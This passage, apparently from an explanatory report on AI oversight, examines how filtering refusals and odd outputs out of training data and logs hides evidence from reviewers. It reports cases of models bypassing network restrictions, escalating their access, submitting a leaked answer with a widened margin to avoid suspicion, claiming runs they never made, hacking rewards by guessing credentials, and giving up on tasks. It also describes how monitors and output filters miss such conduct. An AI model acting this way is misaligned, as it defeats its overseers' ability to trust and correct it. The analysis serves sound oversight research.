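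Hartford took the training data for WizardLM, 70,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and removed answers that looked like refusals or that he considered biased. He then repeated the original training on the rest. The resulting model was much more compliant, including with requests that ChatGPT declined.

In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, Simon Willison compared the filtered dataset with the original, which was still online. The filtered version, confusingly named "unfiltered", was missing 15,026 answers, or 21.5 per cent of the original. He read a few of the missing answers at random and soon found harmless ones. One instruction asked for the most frequent digit in a text but didn't include the text, and the answer apologised and asked for it. Willison then found the filtering script, which was essentially a long list of forbidden phrases. He didn't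 measure how many removals were mistakes, so the 21.5 per cent is not an estimate of how often the teacher refused.

### What phrase matching catches

Willison quotes ten of the forbidden phrases. Some are typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry," and "I cannot assist". Others are ordinary, such as "respectful", "morally" and "I'm an", which can begin a sentence about almost anything. Researchers still use such lists, though often only to count refusals. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) lists 22 phrases, including "sorry", "I can't", "as an AI", "illegal" and "harmful", as a quick way to detect refusals. The table shows what each list would remove from eight invented answers if a developer used it as a filter.

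| Invented answer | Declines? | Ten phrases from 2023 | 22 phrases from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with breaking into an account. | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| I can't see an attachment. Could you paste the text? | Yes | Kept | Removed |
| That is not something I will help with. | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| I would rather not go on with this story. | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| As an AI, I may be wrong about this dose, so check with a pharmacist. | No | Kept | Removed |
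| I'm an unreliable guide to anything after my training ended. | No | Removed | Kept |
| Boiling the water kills most harmful bacteria. | No | Kept | Removed |
| Keep the letter short and respectful. | No | Removed | Kept |

The older list removes one of the four refusals and two of the four other answers. The newer list removes two of each. Both miss the answer that sounds most like a preference, because it uses none of the stock phrases. The sample is too small and artificial to estimate error rates, but it shows how a filter can delete useful statements about uncertainty while leaving refusals in the data.

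*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) began with 15,000 questions and dropped those whose answers contained phrases such as "as an AI", "I don't have", "I lack emotions" and "I'm not human", which left 11,515. The rejected questions were typically about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations. Removing them was reasonable for a study of how well models answer questions. But if a developer cleaned SFT data the same way, the student would see few examples of how to answer questions about its own nature. A reviewer of the cleaned data also couldn't tell how often, or in what words, the teacher had denied having feelings.

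Deleting a refusal often also deletes the reason for it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a safety dataset and found that most answers containing a refusal began with the refusal and then explained it. The explanation may be the part an investigator needs, since it could cite a rule the developer never wrote.

Rules with other purposes can also remove refusals. *clean sharegpt*, a script for cleaning shared ChatGPT conversations, has a function that flags any text containing "openai" or "chatgpt". Hartford quotes a ChatGPT refusal that describes the model as "an AI developed by OpenAI". The function would flag that refusal, and so would the Olmo 3 rule against naming other developers. A discard log would list the removal under a rule about company names, so someone counting removed refusals would miss it.

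Language models can detect refusals more accurately. The researchers behind *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that a model acting as judge did better than keyword matching. They asked the judge twice about each text and counted a refusal if it said yes at least once. This catches more refusals but also raises more false alarms. If the judge wrongly says yes with probability e, and its two errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is

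1 − (1 − e)²,

so an error rate of 5 per cent becomes almost 10 per cent. Their definition also counted empty or garbled output as a refusal. That suited a study of whether models would edit social media posts, but an investigator would want to keep a technical failure separate from an apparent decision not to help.

### Refusals marked as the worse answer

Developers can also keep refusals in the data and train the model against them. Bhalla and others at the interpretability company Goodfire found examples in Dolci, the open dataset of about 260,000 answer pairs used for Olmo 3's preference training. In some pairs the refusal is marked as the worse answer, so training on them with DPO makes the model less likely to refuse.

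Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out to predict what a model would learn from such pairs before anyone trained it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations down into *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the better answer, −1 if it is active only in the worse one, and 0 otherwise. The team averaged the scores over groups of related features and sorted the pairs into clusters with similar content. For cluster k and feature group m, they then calculated

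Δ = (average score inside cluster k) − (average score outside it).

Suppose a cluster has 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, a refusal feature is active only in the worse answer, and in 10 it is active only in the better one. The average score is (10 − 60)/100 = −0.5. If the average elsewhere is +0.1, Δ is −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, which suggests that training on this cluster makes the model refuse less. Across feature groups, the predictions closely matched the changes after DPO (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

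In one pair from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that finds a dealer in an illicit substance. The better answer plays along and the worse one refuses. Another cluster contains fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The better answers describe this in vivid detail, while the worse ones politely decline. A test for that would be hard to think of in advance.

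Bhalla and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a similar dataset called Tulu 3 for the largest. After DPO, the models complied with more harmful requests, but they also refused fewer harmless ones and scored higher on general benchmarks. A developer who looked only at those scores and mistaken refusals would have seen an improvement.

The research doesn't establish how many pairs mark a justified refusal as worse, and Goodfire sells software for this kind of analysis. But the loss of safeguards also appeared in standard public tests, which don't depend on the company's method.

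Deleting the faulty pairs can prevent some of the damage, but it can't teach more caution than the remaining data contain. Bhalla and colleagues got more consistent results by changing the reward from r to

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly an answer expresses a concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign rewards the concept instead. Applied to refusal, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The gas-and-fish stories were harder to get rid of. The team filtered them out of the preference data with a phrase rule, yet DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write them, perhaps because the earlier SFT data held a much larger cluster of them.

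A reviewer who searches all the answers in such a dataset for refusals might conclude that it trains models to be cautious, when many of those refusals are examples of what not to do. A reviewer who is given only the better answers wouldn't see those refusals at all.

### Four kinds of refusal

A reviewer needs to know why a model declined a request before deciding whether the refusal matters. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes requests that a model should not carry out from those it cannot. It divides refusals into 16 categories, and one answer can belong to several. The researchers also released more than 8,600 labelled examples from public training datasets.

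Even recognising a refusal takes judgement. Four people labelled each example in a smaller set of 500, and von Recum and colleagues define a refusal as an answer that at least a fraction τ of the annotators label as a refusal. If two of the four do, the answer counts at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.75. Partial refusals, in which the model does most of a task but leaves out one step, seem especially likely to count at one threshold but not another.

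For oversight, it is useful to add misunderstandings and apparent preferences to the two broad types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Application of a policy | The model declines to write a phishing email. | It writes an equally difficult email with a harmless purpose, or its answer changes when the developer changes the rule. |
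| Inability | The model declines to summarise a file it can't open. | It completes the task once it has the file or the right tool. |
| Misreading of the request | The model declines to explain how to kill a computer process. | It answers when the user words the same request more clearly. |
| Apparent preference | The model declines to finish a harmless but tedious sorting task. | It is able to do the task, no rule forbids it, and it still declines under several wordings or picks other work when given a choice. |

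The last kind is only *apparent* because a consistent pattern of choices doesn't settle whether the model has any interests.

The wording of a refusal often does little to explain why the model refused. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that GPT-4 mostly gave the same one-sentence refusal, word for word, on the paper's test prompts. A model can also give the wrong reason. Suppose an agent declines to edit a file, saying it has no access, but the log shows that it edited the same file ten minutes earlier. It may have misread an error message, or it may be avoiding the task. To find out which, an investigator would have to rerun the task from the same point, changing one thing at a time, which is rarely possible once a filter has deleted the record.

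### Leaving without refusing

If a model can stop only by refusing, an apparent preference is hard to tell from the other kinds. Ensign and colleagues therefore gave models a separate way to leave a conversation, using three methods:

- **A tool.** The model could call a tool if it would prefer to switch to a new interaction.
- **A phrase.** The model could write a particular word in its answer for the same purpose.
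- **A question.** After each answer, a temporary message asked whether the model wanted to continue or switch. The researchers then deleted the exchange, so it did not affect later answers.

In each case, they told the model that its choice would not actually end the conversation.

Researchers tested three open models on real conversations between people and ChatGPT from two public collections. Each model answered every user message in turn. Depending on the model and method, the models chose to leave at some point in 0.28 to 32 per cent of conversations.

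These figures are probably too high. The earlier answers in each conversation came from a different model, and further tests suggested that this could raise the rate of leaving up to fourfold. The question method also produced false exits. If a user had been asking for translations, for example, the model sometimes treated the question about leaving as the next text to translate. Of 8,319 exits by one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1,852 (22 per cent) were such errors. After allowing for both problems, the researchers estimate that the rate of leaving is between 0.06 and 7 per cent.

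Before those corrections, the models left without refusing in 0 to 13 per cent of the real conversations. The figures for the tool and phrase methods are approximate. A model that leaves may write nothing else, so the researchers measured refusals in separate runs where the models could not leave, then multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves half the time, the calculation gives 0.25, but the true rate could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

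Models left conversations over harmful requests and abusive users, but also over disgusting topics and users who insisted on playing the assistant. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. When asked why, it wrote that it might otherwise give more incorrect information. The researchers warn that such explanations can be unreliable. Taken at face value, Qwen's explanation describes a limit on its ability more than a dislike of the conversation.

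How often a model left a conversation depended heavily on how the researchers asked. On neutral prompts, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left 59 per cent of the time when the question mentioned leaving first, but only 11 per cent when it mentioned continuing first. This was an extreme case, since the model left often whatever the subject, but Qwen's bias towards one position also reversed when the researchers shortened the question. Replacing "switch to a new interaction" with "end this chat" had mixed effects across models and methods. Rewording mostly changed how often a model left rather than which kinds of conversation it left, while changing the method also changed which prompts led it to leave. A single rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model prefers unless it stays similar under different wordings and methods.

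Ensign and colleagues also tested the effect of suppressing refusals in two Qwen models with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Without a jailbreak, the models left without refusing on 0 to 2 per cent of a set of artificial test prompts. With one, they did so on up to 34 per cent. A jailbreak may itself be a reason to leave, so this doesn't establish that the models had a preference for leaving before the jailbreak.

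Three versions of Qwen3-8B that other developers had edited to refuse less avoid that difficulty. The rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3 per cent to as much as 31 per cent, but only for some versions and exit methods. With the question method, two of the three left less often than the original. At least in some cases, then, removing refusals did not remove whatever led the model to leave. These models were edited after training, and filtering refusals out of the training data, as Hartford did, might have a different effect.

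Models can also decline to answer in ways that neither a phrase list nor an exit option would record. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a tool that only produced a random word. The model used the tool to avoid answering, and in its reasoning described it as a way to "sidestep the issue". A filter that checked only final answers would have missed what was, in effect, a refusal, because the final answer was just a random word.

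### Instances that gave up

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a similar gap in monitoring during real work. The company used language models to rate Mythos Preview's apparent emotional state, from strongly negative to strongly positive. When the company and outside partners used the model, the ratings were negative in only 1 to 2 per cent of cases, almost always when it was failing at a task.

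Several users, however, reported that instances of the model inside the company had given up. The instances claimed that the task was too difficult and that they did not wish to continue, and they kept refusing after several more exchanges. The emotion monitoring missed these cases. Anthropic learned of them only from users, whose reports were frequent enough that the company thinks the cases may be more than isolated incidents.

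One likely reason the monitor missed these cases is that it rated emotional tone, which would be neutral when a model declines calmly. A second monitor that checks whether the model stopped before finishing, and what reason the model gave, would probably catch more of them. It would also need access to logs of unfinished work, which teams often drop as failed runs.

The reports fit more than one kind of refusal. The instances claimed that the work was too difficult, which suggests inability, and that they did not wish to continue, which suggests a preference. In a separate test, Anthropic had the model choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks. It tended to prefer the harder ones, and its rankings stayed fairly stable under most rewordings (correlations of 0.73 to 0.89), so a general dislike of difficult work is an unlikely explanation for the refusals.

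Choosing a hard task at the start is different from continuing after hours of failed attempts. Investigators could restart several instances from the point where one gave up, giving some the full history and others only the unfinished task. If only those with the history stopped, the task's difficulty alone would not explain why.

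## When is an odd output a sign of a training fault or an unintended goal?

Refusals are easy to recognise even when their cause is unclear, but other odd outputs, such as a strange word, a guessed password or a page of gibberish, have no common form. Some result from a *training fault*, in which a reward, a dataset or a broken exercise taught the model something nobody intended. Others might be signs of an *unintended goal*, a lasting tendency to bring about some result the developers did not choose, by whatever means a situation allows. A fault can also produce such a goal, so finding one does not rule out the other. A single odd record rarely settles the cause, so investigators usually need to compare many records, each with its context. They cannot do this if a filter has deleted the oddities one by one.

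### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case, in which the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

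The increase did not look especially alarming at the time. A rise of 175 per cent means 2.75 times as many mentions, so a word that used to appear in one answer in 10,000 would still appear in fewer than three in 10,000. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the percentage does not show how often users saw the word "goblin".

With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, mentions rose further. Some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo. A second internal analysis found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses shows how much more frequent they were:

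(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78.

Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit with each release. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same tasks that did not. A reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited, it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

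If creature words made no difference to the reward, outputs containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The smallest audit that could produce the figure is 16 datasets out of 21, and tossing a coin for each dataset would give 16 or more only about once in 75 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even for an audit that small, but the figure doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured goblins.

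The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet other users were seeing goblins too. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI explains the spread as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded rollouts mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often. Developers then reuse some of these rollouts as SFT data, and the model learns the tic as an ordinary way of writing. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found an unexpected number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

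The account is convincing, but its evidence for the spread is indirect. OpenAI does not report the most direct test, which would be to train a second model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex to suppress the mentions and published a command for users who want them back.

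### If the words had been filtered out at first sight

In November 2025, a simple rule could have replaced "goblin" and "gremlin" in every answer before the user saw it and before the software stored it. Complaints about the words would have stopped, but the logs would no longer have contained the first real clue, that the words were concentrated in one personality. Finding that pattern required records of both the word and the user's settings. The RL rollouts would still have existed, but nobody would have had much reason to search them for these words.

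The reward would still have favoured creatures. With two words blocked, users might have seen more raccoons and pigeons instead. If the team had blocked those words too, it would have faced the same problem with another animal.

Filtering only the SFT data would have been more useful, because it would have broken the loop where developers reuse the model's outputs. But the reward would still have strengthened the habit in each new round of RL. OpenAI did eventually filter by word after the investigation, but it removed the reward at the same time, so its account does not show how much each change contributed.

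Goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because software can count how often a word appears. The same route could spread a habit that few users would notice and that a reviewer could not find by searching for a single word. For example, a reward meant to encourage a confident tone might favour rollouts in which the model claims to have checked its work, and those claims might then spread to other settings through reused outputs.

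### Looking inside training rollouts

Anthropic looked for odd behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview before users could report it. In one review, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the RL training. Tools based on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers read a selection. In about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data and shortcut its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01 per cent of episodes. In about 0.2 per cent, it gave itself more access to the system it was working on after being blocked. Some oddities looked more like malfunctions, such as repeating a failed action hundreds of times or switching language in the middle of code.

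In every case of network access the researchers saw, the model used the access only to complete its task. They found no sign of an unexpected coherent goal. Such a goal would have been more plausible if the model had used the access for something unrelated to the task.

A second review relied on the model's activations. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested, and distress. They added notable features from earlier investigations. From time to time they sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each one. If x_t is the activation of a feature at token t, the transcript's score for that feature is

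M = the largest value of x_t in the transcript.

The pipeline flagged the transcript if M fell in the top 1 per cent of scores from a calibration set, a separate collection used to establish what is normal. Because M is a maximum, a few suspicious words can get a very long transcript flagged, whereas an average would dilute them. Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged because they have more chances to produce a high value.

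This threshold flags a lot of ordinary material. If the new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags 1 per cent of them. With k features that vary independently, the share that at least one feature flags is

1 − 0.99^k,

or about 40 per cent for 50 features. Related features tend to be active together, so the real share would be lower, but people still could not read everything. A pipeline based on Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. It removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. After a further filter for concerning behaviour, researchers read the worst clusters themselves.

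Removing the uninteresting clusters is sensible, but a transcript in which the model writes a story and also misleads the user could be thrown out with the other stories. Anthropic does not report how many clusters it removed, or whether anyone checked a sample of them. Using Claude to judge Claude also adds a small risk of lenient grading. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer model Claude Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour about 0.1 points more leniently on a 10-point scale when told that Claude had produced it.

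Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that this screening revealed, but it never used the activations as a training signal. Training on them might have hidden the problems from the screening, as can happen when reasoning traces are used as a training signal.

### The missing deletion tool

In one flagged episode, the model had to make a code change that involved deleting some files. Because of a bug in the exercise, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this plan, a feature that the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

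The solution was valid, so a reviewer who checked only the finished code would have had little reason to investigate. The exercise itself was faulty, but Anthropic worried about what the model might learn from it. The missing tool could imply that the model was not supposed to delete anything. If training rewards the model for ignoring a restriction that it internally represents as a moral one, it may become more willing to ignore other restrictions. Discarding the episode as a broken exercise would keep the model from learning this from it, but the bug would remain in the training environment unless somebody traced it.

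A feature's label summarises the texts that activate it, so it does not show that the model felt guilty, or even that the feature makes bad behaviour more likely. In another experiment, researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code while the model was searching for login credentials. The model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means, apparently without considering the risky route. A warning feature can therefore be active either when the model misbehaves or when it hesitates and so avoids misbehaving.

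Activations are more informative when they change at a particular moment. In one task, the answer was stored in database records that an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions to leave alone. The model then wrote too broad a search while it was fixing an unrelated problem, and the answer appeared. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once it had seen the answer, features associated with cheating became strongly active. It then submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious. The only oddity in the final answer was a slightly wide margin, which a cleaning rule would not catch and a reviewer could easily take for caution.

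For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a method that needs no list of concepts. A *natural language autoencoder* turns the activations at a given word into a short English description. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts using these descriptions and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude clustered the findings, and people reviewed the clusters. In one coding session, the model could not run programs but wrote that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs". At those words, the autoencoder described the experiment as invented.

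This method can find problems that nobody thought to list. However, Anthropic applied it to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it could not catch an episode that looked normal from outside, as the emptied files did. The descriptions may also be wrong. Anthropic warned that a similar method used on Mythos Preview can produce false details, and Anthropic gave more weight to concepts that appeared at several points in a transcript.

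In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also stresses the need for auditing techniques that do not depend on the model's written reasoning.

### Searching for the source

To find out where Mythos Preview's misbehaviour came from, Anthropic took transcripts in which it had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the finished model continue them. The finished model cheated on tasks and acted without permission more often than the pretrained one, but concealed things and took destructive actions slightly less often. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts came from later versions of the model, and the pretrained model may simply have continued a pattern already in the text.

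The researchers then tried to explain the increases by looking at features, with little success. The effect of a given feature on behaviour often changed during training. They also tried a much simpler method, searching the training data for exact matches to key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour. This sometimes turned up data that had specifically reinforced closely related actions. Anthropic concluded that examples like these may explain at least some of the behaviour better than any general mechanism inside the model.

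A match of this kind is evidence for a training fault. If an agent keeps disabling a safety check with an unusual command, and the same command appears in hundreds of rewarded rollouts, there is less reason to think the agent wants to avoid oversight. Finding no match is much weaker evidence for an unintended goal. The relevant examples may use different words, and the experiments with number sequences showed that data can pass on a trait without mentioning it. The search also fails if the team deleted the rollouts, or didn't keep the rewards that show which ones training reinforced.

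According to the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, some computer-use exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials during RL. Related reward hacking then appeared in exercises that Anthropic had held back from training. As with the goblins, a reward in one setting had changed behaviour in others. Anthropic audited every exercise of this type and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

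In such cases the distinction between a fault and a goal is unclear. A model that guesses passwords only where guessing has earned a reward has learned a trick, but one that also guesses them in new settings has learned something more general, perhaps that access is worth getting by any means available. Removing the faulty exercises protects later models but does not by itself undo what the current one has learned. In a post on incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove exercises that encourage misaligned behaviour, and calls the field "unsettled science".

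### Do repeated choices show a goal?

An investigator can also look for an unintended goal by offering a model choices. One odd choice may be noise, and a team cleaning its data might reasonably discard it as inconsistent. If the model keeps making that choice when the question is reworded, noise is a less likely explanation.

A stricter test checks whether many of a model's choices are consistent with one another. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its choices form a cycle, so the options can't be ranked. Random answers to the three questions would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible cases. When cycles are rare, an investigator can give each option a number, its *utility*, so that the model usually picks the option with the higher utility. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and others, argues that language models have coherent value systems of this kind, which go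 beyond repeating biases from their training data. It also studies how models trade one good against another and whether they value power. If the paper is right, an odd answer could reflect a consistent set of values.

Later evidence from Mythos Preview supports the claim of consistency but makes its meaning less clear. Anthropic asked the model to choose between a situation where the company changed the model's circumstances in a way it had suggested in interviews, such as by giving it a say in its own training, and one where the model helped a user or avoided harm. Anthropic had not directly trained the model to want these changes, and wanted to know whether its desire for them would override the values it had been trained to hold.

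The researchers put each choice to the model 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options. They calculated a *flip rate*, the share of answers that disagreed with the model's own majority. If m of n answers agree with the majority,

flip rate = 1 − m/n.

The flip rate was 8 per cent for Mythos Preview and below 24 per cent for every model tested. A model that answered by coin toss would have an expected flip rate of about 43 per cent over 30 questions, since even random answers produce a small majority. A rate of 8 per cent is two or three answers out of 30. For any one choice, the probability that 30 coin tosses would give two or fewer dissenting answers is less than one in a million, so noise cannot explain the result.

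Framing had a much larger effect. With no mention of who was asking, Mythos Preview chose a change to its circumstances over saving a user a few hours of work in 59 per cent of cases. The figure was 83 per cent when the question was presented as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team, and 91 per cent when the prompt also included the claim that training might have led models to undervalue their own welfare. (The system card swaps the last two figures in one place, but its results for other models suggest this order.) When the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as a user being insulted, the model chose the change only 12 per cent of the time.

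The model's answers stayed stable when the wording changed slightly but shifted when the context suggested what the questioner might hope to hear. The model may have a real preference that it expresses more freely to some people, or it may adapt its answers to its audience. The models' ranking from most to least inclined to choose such changes stayed the same under every framing, which suggests that the test measures some real difference between them.

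Consistent statements may also fail to predict behaviour. Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies AI welfare, tested two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview. The model's reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it chose. For example, it reported preferring creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. The model did tend to choose harder tasks in Anthropic's own test, but that test used a different set of tasks, so the two results may not conflict.

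Eleos also found that the model wrote cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks when told the user did not care whether they got done. It did not do this with other mundane tasks. A reviewer who saw only an ordinary log of the completed work would have had no reason to suspect reluctance.

A goal should affect what a model does as well as what it writes about its preferences. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if the model pursued the same result in unrelated tasks, gave up something else to get it, and found another way to get it when the first was blocked. Consistent answers to hypothetical questions are a reason to run such tests.

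### Which anomalies deserve an investigation?

Most anomalies are harmless, and a team that investigated all of them would waste much of its time. Many occur by chance. If a team compares the frequency of 10,000 words in two versions of a model and flags every difference so large that chance would produce it only 1 per cent of the time, it will flag about 100 words even if the versions don't really differ. It would make no sense to investigate each of those words as thoroughly as the goblins were investigated.

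Four criteria help a team choose which odd outputs to investigate. A behaviour that clusters in one setting, product or type of task probably has a local cause, which is easier to find. A behaviour that grows more common across model versions is probably not due to chance. If a team tests 10,000 words at the 1 per cent level, only about one would pass by chance in two independent comparisons. A behaviour that recurs when the prompt is reworded is not an accident of one prompt. A behaviour linked to a reward is the most urgent to investigate, because training will keep strengthening it until someone changes the reward.

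The table applies these criteria to five of the cases.

| Case | Clustered? | Growing across versions? | Recurs in other wordings or settings? | Linked to a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Yes, in one personality | Yes | Yes, also without the Nerdy prompt | Yes |
| Guessed credentials, Mythos 5.1 | Yes, in some computer exercises | Not reported | Yes, related hacking in held-out exercises | Yes |
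| Emptied files, Mythos Preview | Single episode | Not reported | Not reported | Possibly, since the solution was valid |
| Choosing changes to its circumstances over minor help, Mythos Preview | Depends on the change offered | Slightly, from 80% for Opus 4.6 to 83% | Yes, but the rate depends on framing | Not trained directly |
| Gibberish in a test of Mythos 5.1 | Single transcript | Not reported | Not seen in the rest of the sample | None reported |

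Anthropic checked 800 transcripts for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. In one of them, the model wrote a faulty tool call and then produced gibberish. A grader model rated no transcript above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, and the researchers judged that the gibberish did not appear deliberate. It was reasonable not to investigate further, because this was a single case with no sign of a pattern.

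The emptied files meet few of the criteria, but they were still worth investigating because the cause was easy to find and training might have reinforced the behaviour. Severe behaviour can also warrant investigation even if it meets none of the four criteria. If a model broke through a network restriction in 0.01 per cent of episodes, the breaks would look like noise in most statistics, but even one in a real system could do serious damage.

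A capable model with a hidden goal might deliberately act on it only rarely, so that a short test would miss it. Anthropic tested this ability by instructing Mythos Preview to perform a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, in 1 per cent of 4,000 attempts. The model never performed the action unless the prompt supplied a random string or a method for generating one. With such a method, it performed the action in 0.45 per cent of attempts. It is therefore unlikely that Mythos Preview keeps its failures rare on purpose, though a later model may be better at doing so.

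An anomaly can meet the criteria and still be hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the share of audit transcripts in which a model's activations suggest that it took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. That share has grown across versions, from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 43 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

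A team that decides not to pursue an anomaly can still keep the records and note how often it occurred. This takes little effort, and the team may want to reconsider its decision after seeing later versions of the model. OpenAI could measure the 175 per cent rise in mentions of goblins only because it could still count them in answers from before GPT-5.1.

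## What do retries, answer selection and tidied reasoning hide from reviewers?

OpenAI's count of goblins was only as reliable as the stored answers it was based on. In many products, software checks a model's first draft before the user sees it, and may then request another, choose among several, fix the format or substitute a standard message. This usually helps users. But a reviewer whose log contains only final answers can't tell how much of the good behaviour comes from the model and how much from these corrections.

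### Which drafts disappear

| Correction | How it works | What a log of final answers leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | A check rejects a draft and the model tries again | The rejected drafts, their number and the reason for each rejection |
| Best of n | The model writes n answers and a scoring program picks one | The other n − 1 answers and all the scores |
| Majority vote | The model answers n times and software returns the commonest answer | The minority answers and the size of the majority |
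| Format repair | Software closes a bracket, cuts text outside the expected fields or has the model reformat its answer | The original text, including anything in the wrong place |
| Output filter | A classifier blocks an answer, or another model rewrites it | The original answer, and sometimes any sign of the change |

Format repair can delete information that reviewers need, although it looks like the most harmless of these steps. Suppose an agent has to fill in a form with the field "tests passed: yes or no". It enters "yes", then writes underneath that it could not run two of the tests. The extra sentence breaks the format, so the repair step cuts it, and the stored report no longer shows that two tests were not run. In the test of Claude Mythos 5.1 where a faulty tool call ended in gibberish, a repair step might have fixed the call and deleted the gibberish. Anthropic's researchers could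 not then have judged whether it was deliberate.

An output filter can make a model look more cautious than it is. If the filter replaces a harmful answer with "I can't help with that", the log shows what looks like a refusal by the model. A developer who later offers the same model without the filter may find it much less cautious than it appeared in the logs.

Outsiders often don't know whether such a filter exists. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, notes that the model's technical report leaves this unclear. The researchers therefore had a related model, DeepSeek-V3, write an answer from each of R1's reasoning traces, and flagged every case where that answer disagreed in meaning with R1's own. A mismatch is suspicious but doesn't prove filtering, because two models can draw different answers from the same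 reasoning. Anyone with the original drafts could compare them with the final answers.

### A tendency twenty times larger than it looks

Suppose a model writes a million first drafts and misbehaves in 1 per cent of them, for example by inventing a test result. A check catches 95 per cent of the bad drafts, and the model replaces those with clean ones. If p is the share of first drafts that misbehave and c is the share of those that the check catches, the share of bad final answers is

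p × (1 − c) = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 per cent. The model wrote 10,000 bad drafts and users received 500. A reviewer who reads only final answers would put the model's tendency to misbehave at a twentieth of its real size. The table shows what happens if a later version of the model misbehaves twice as often.

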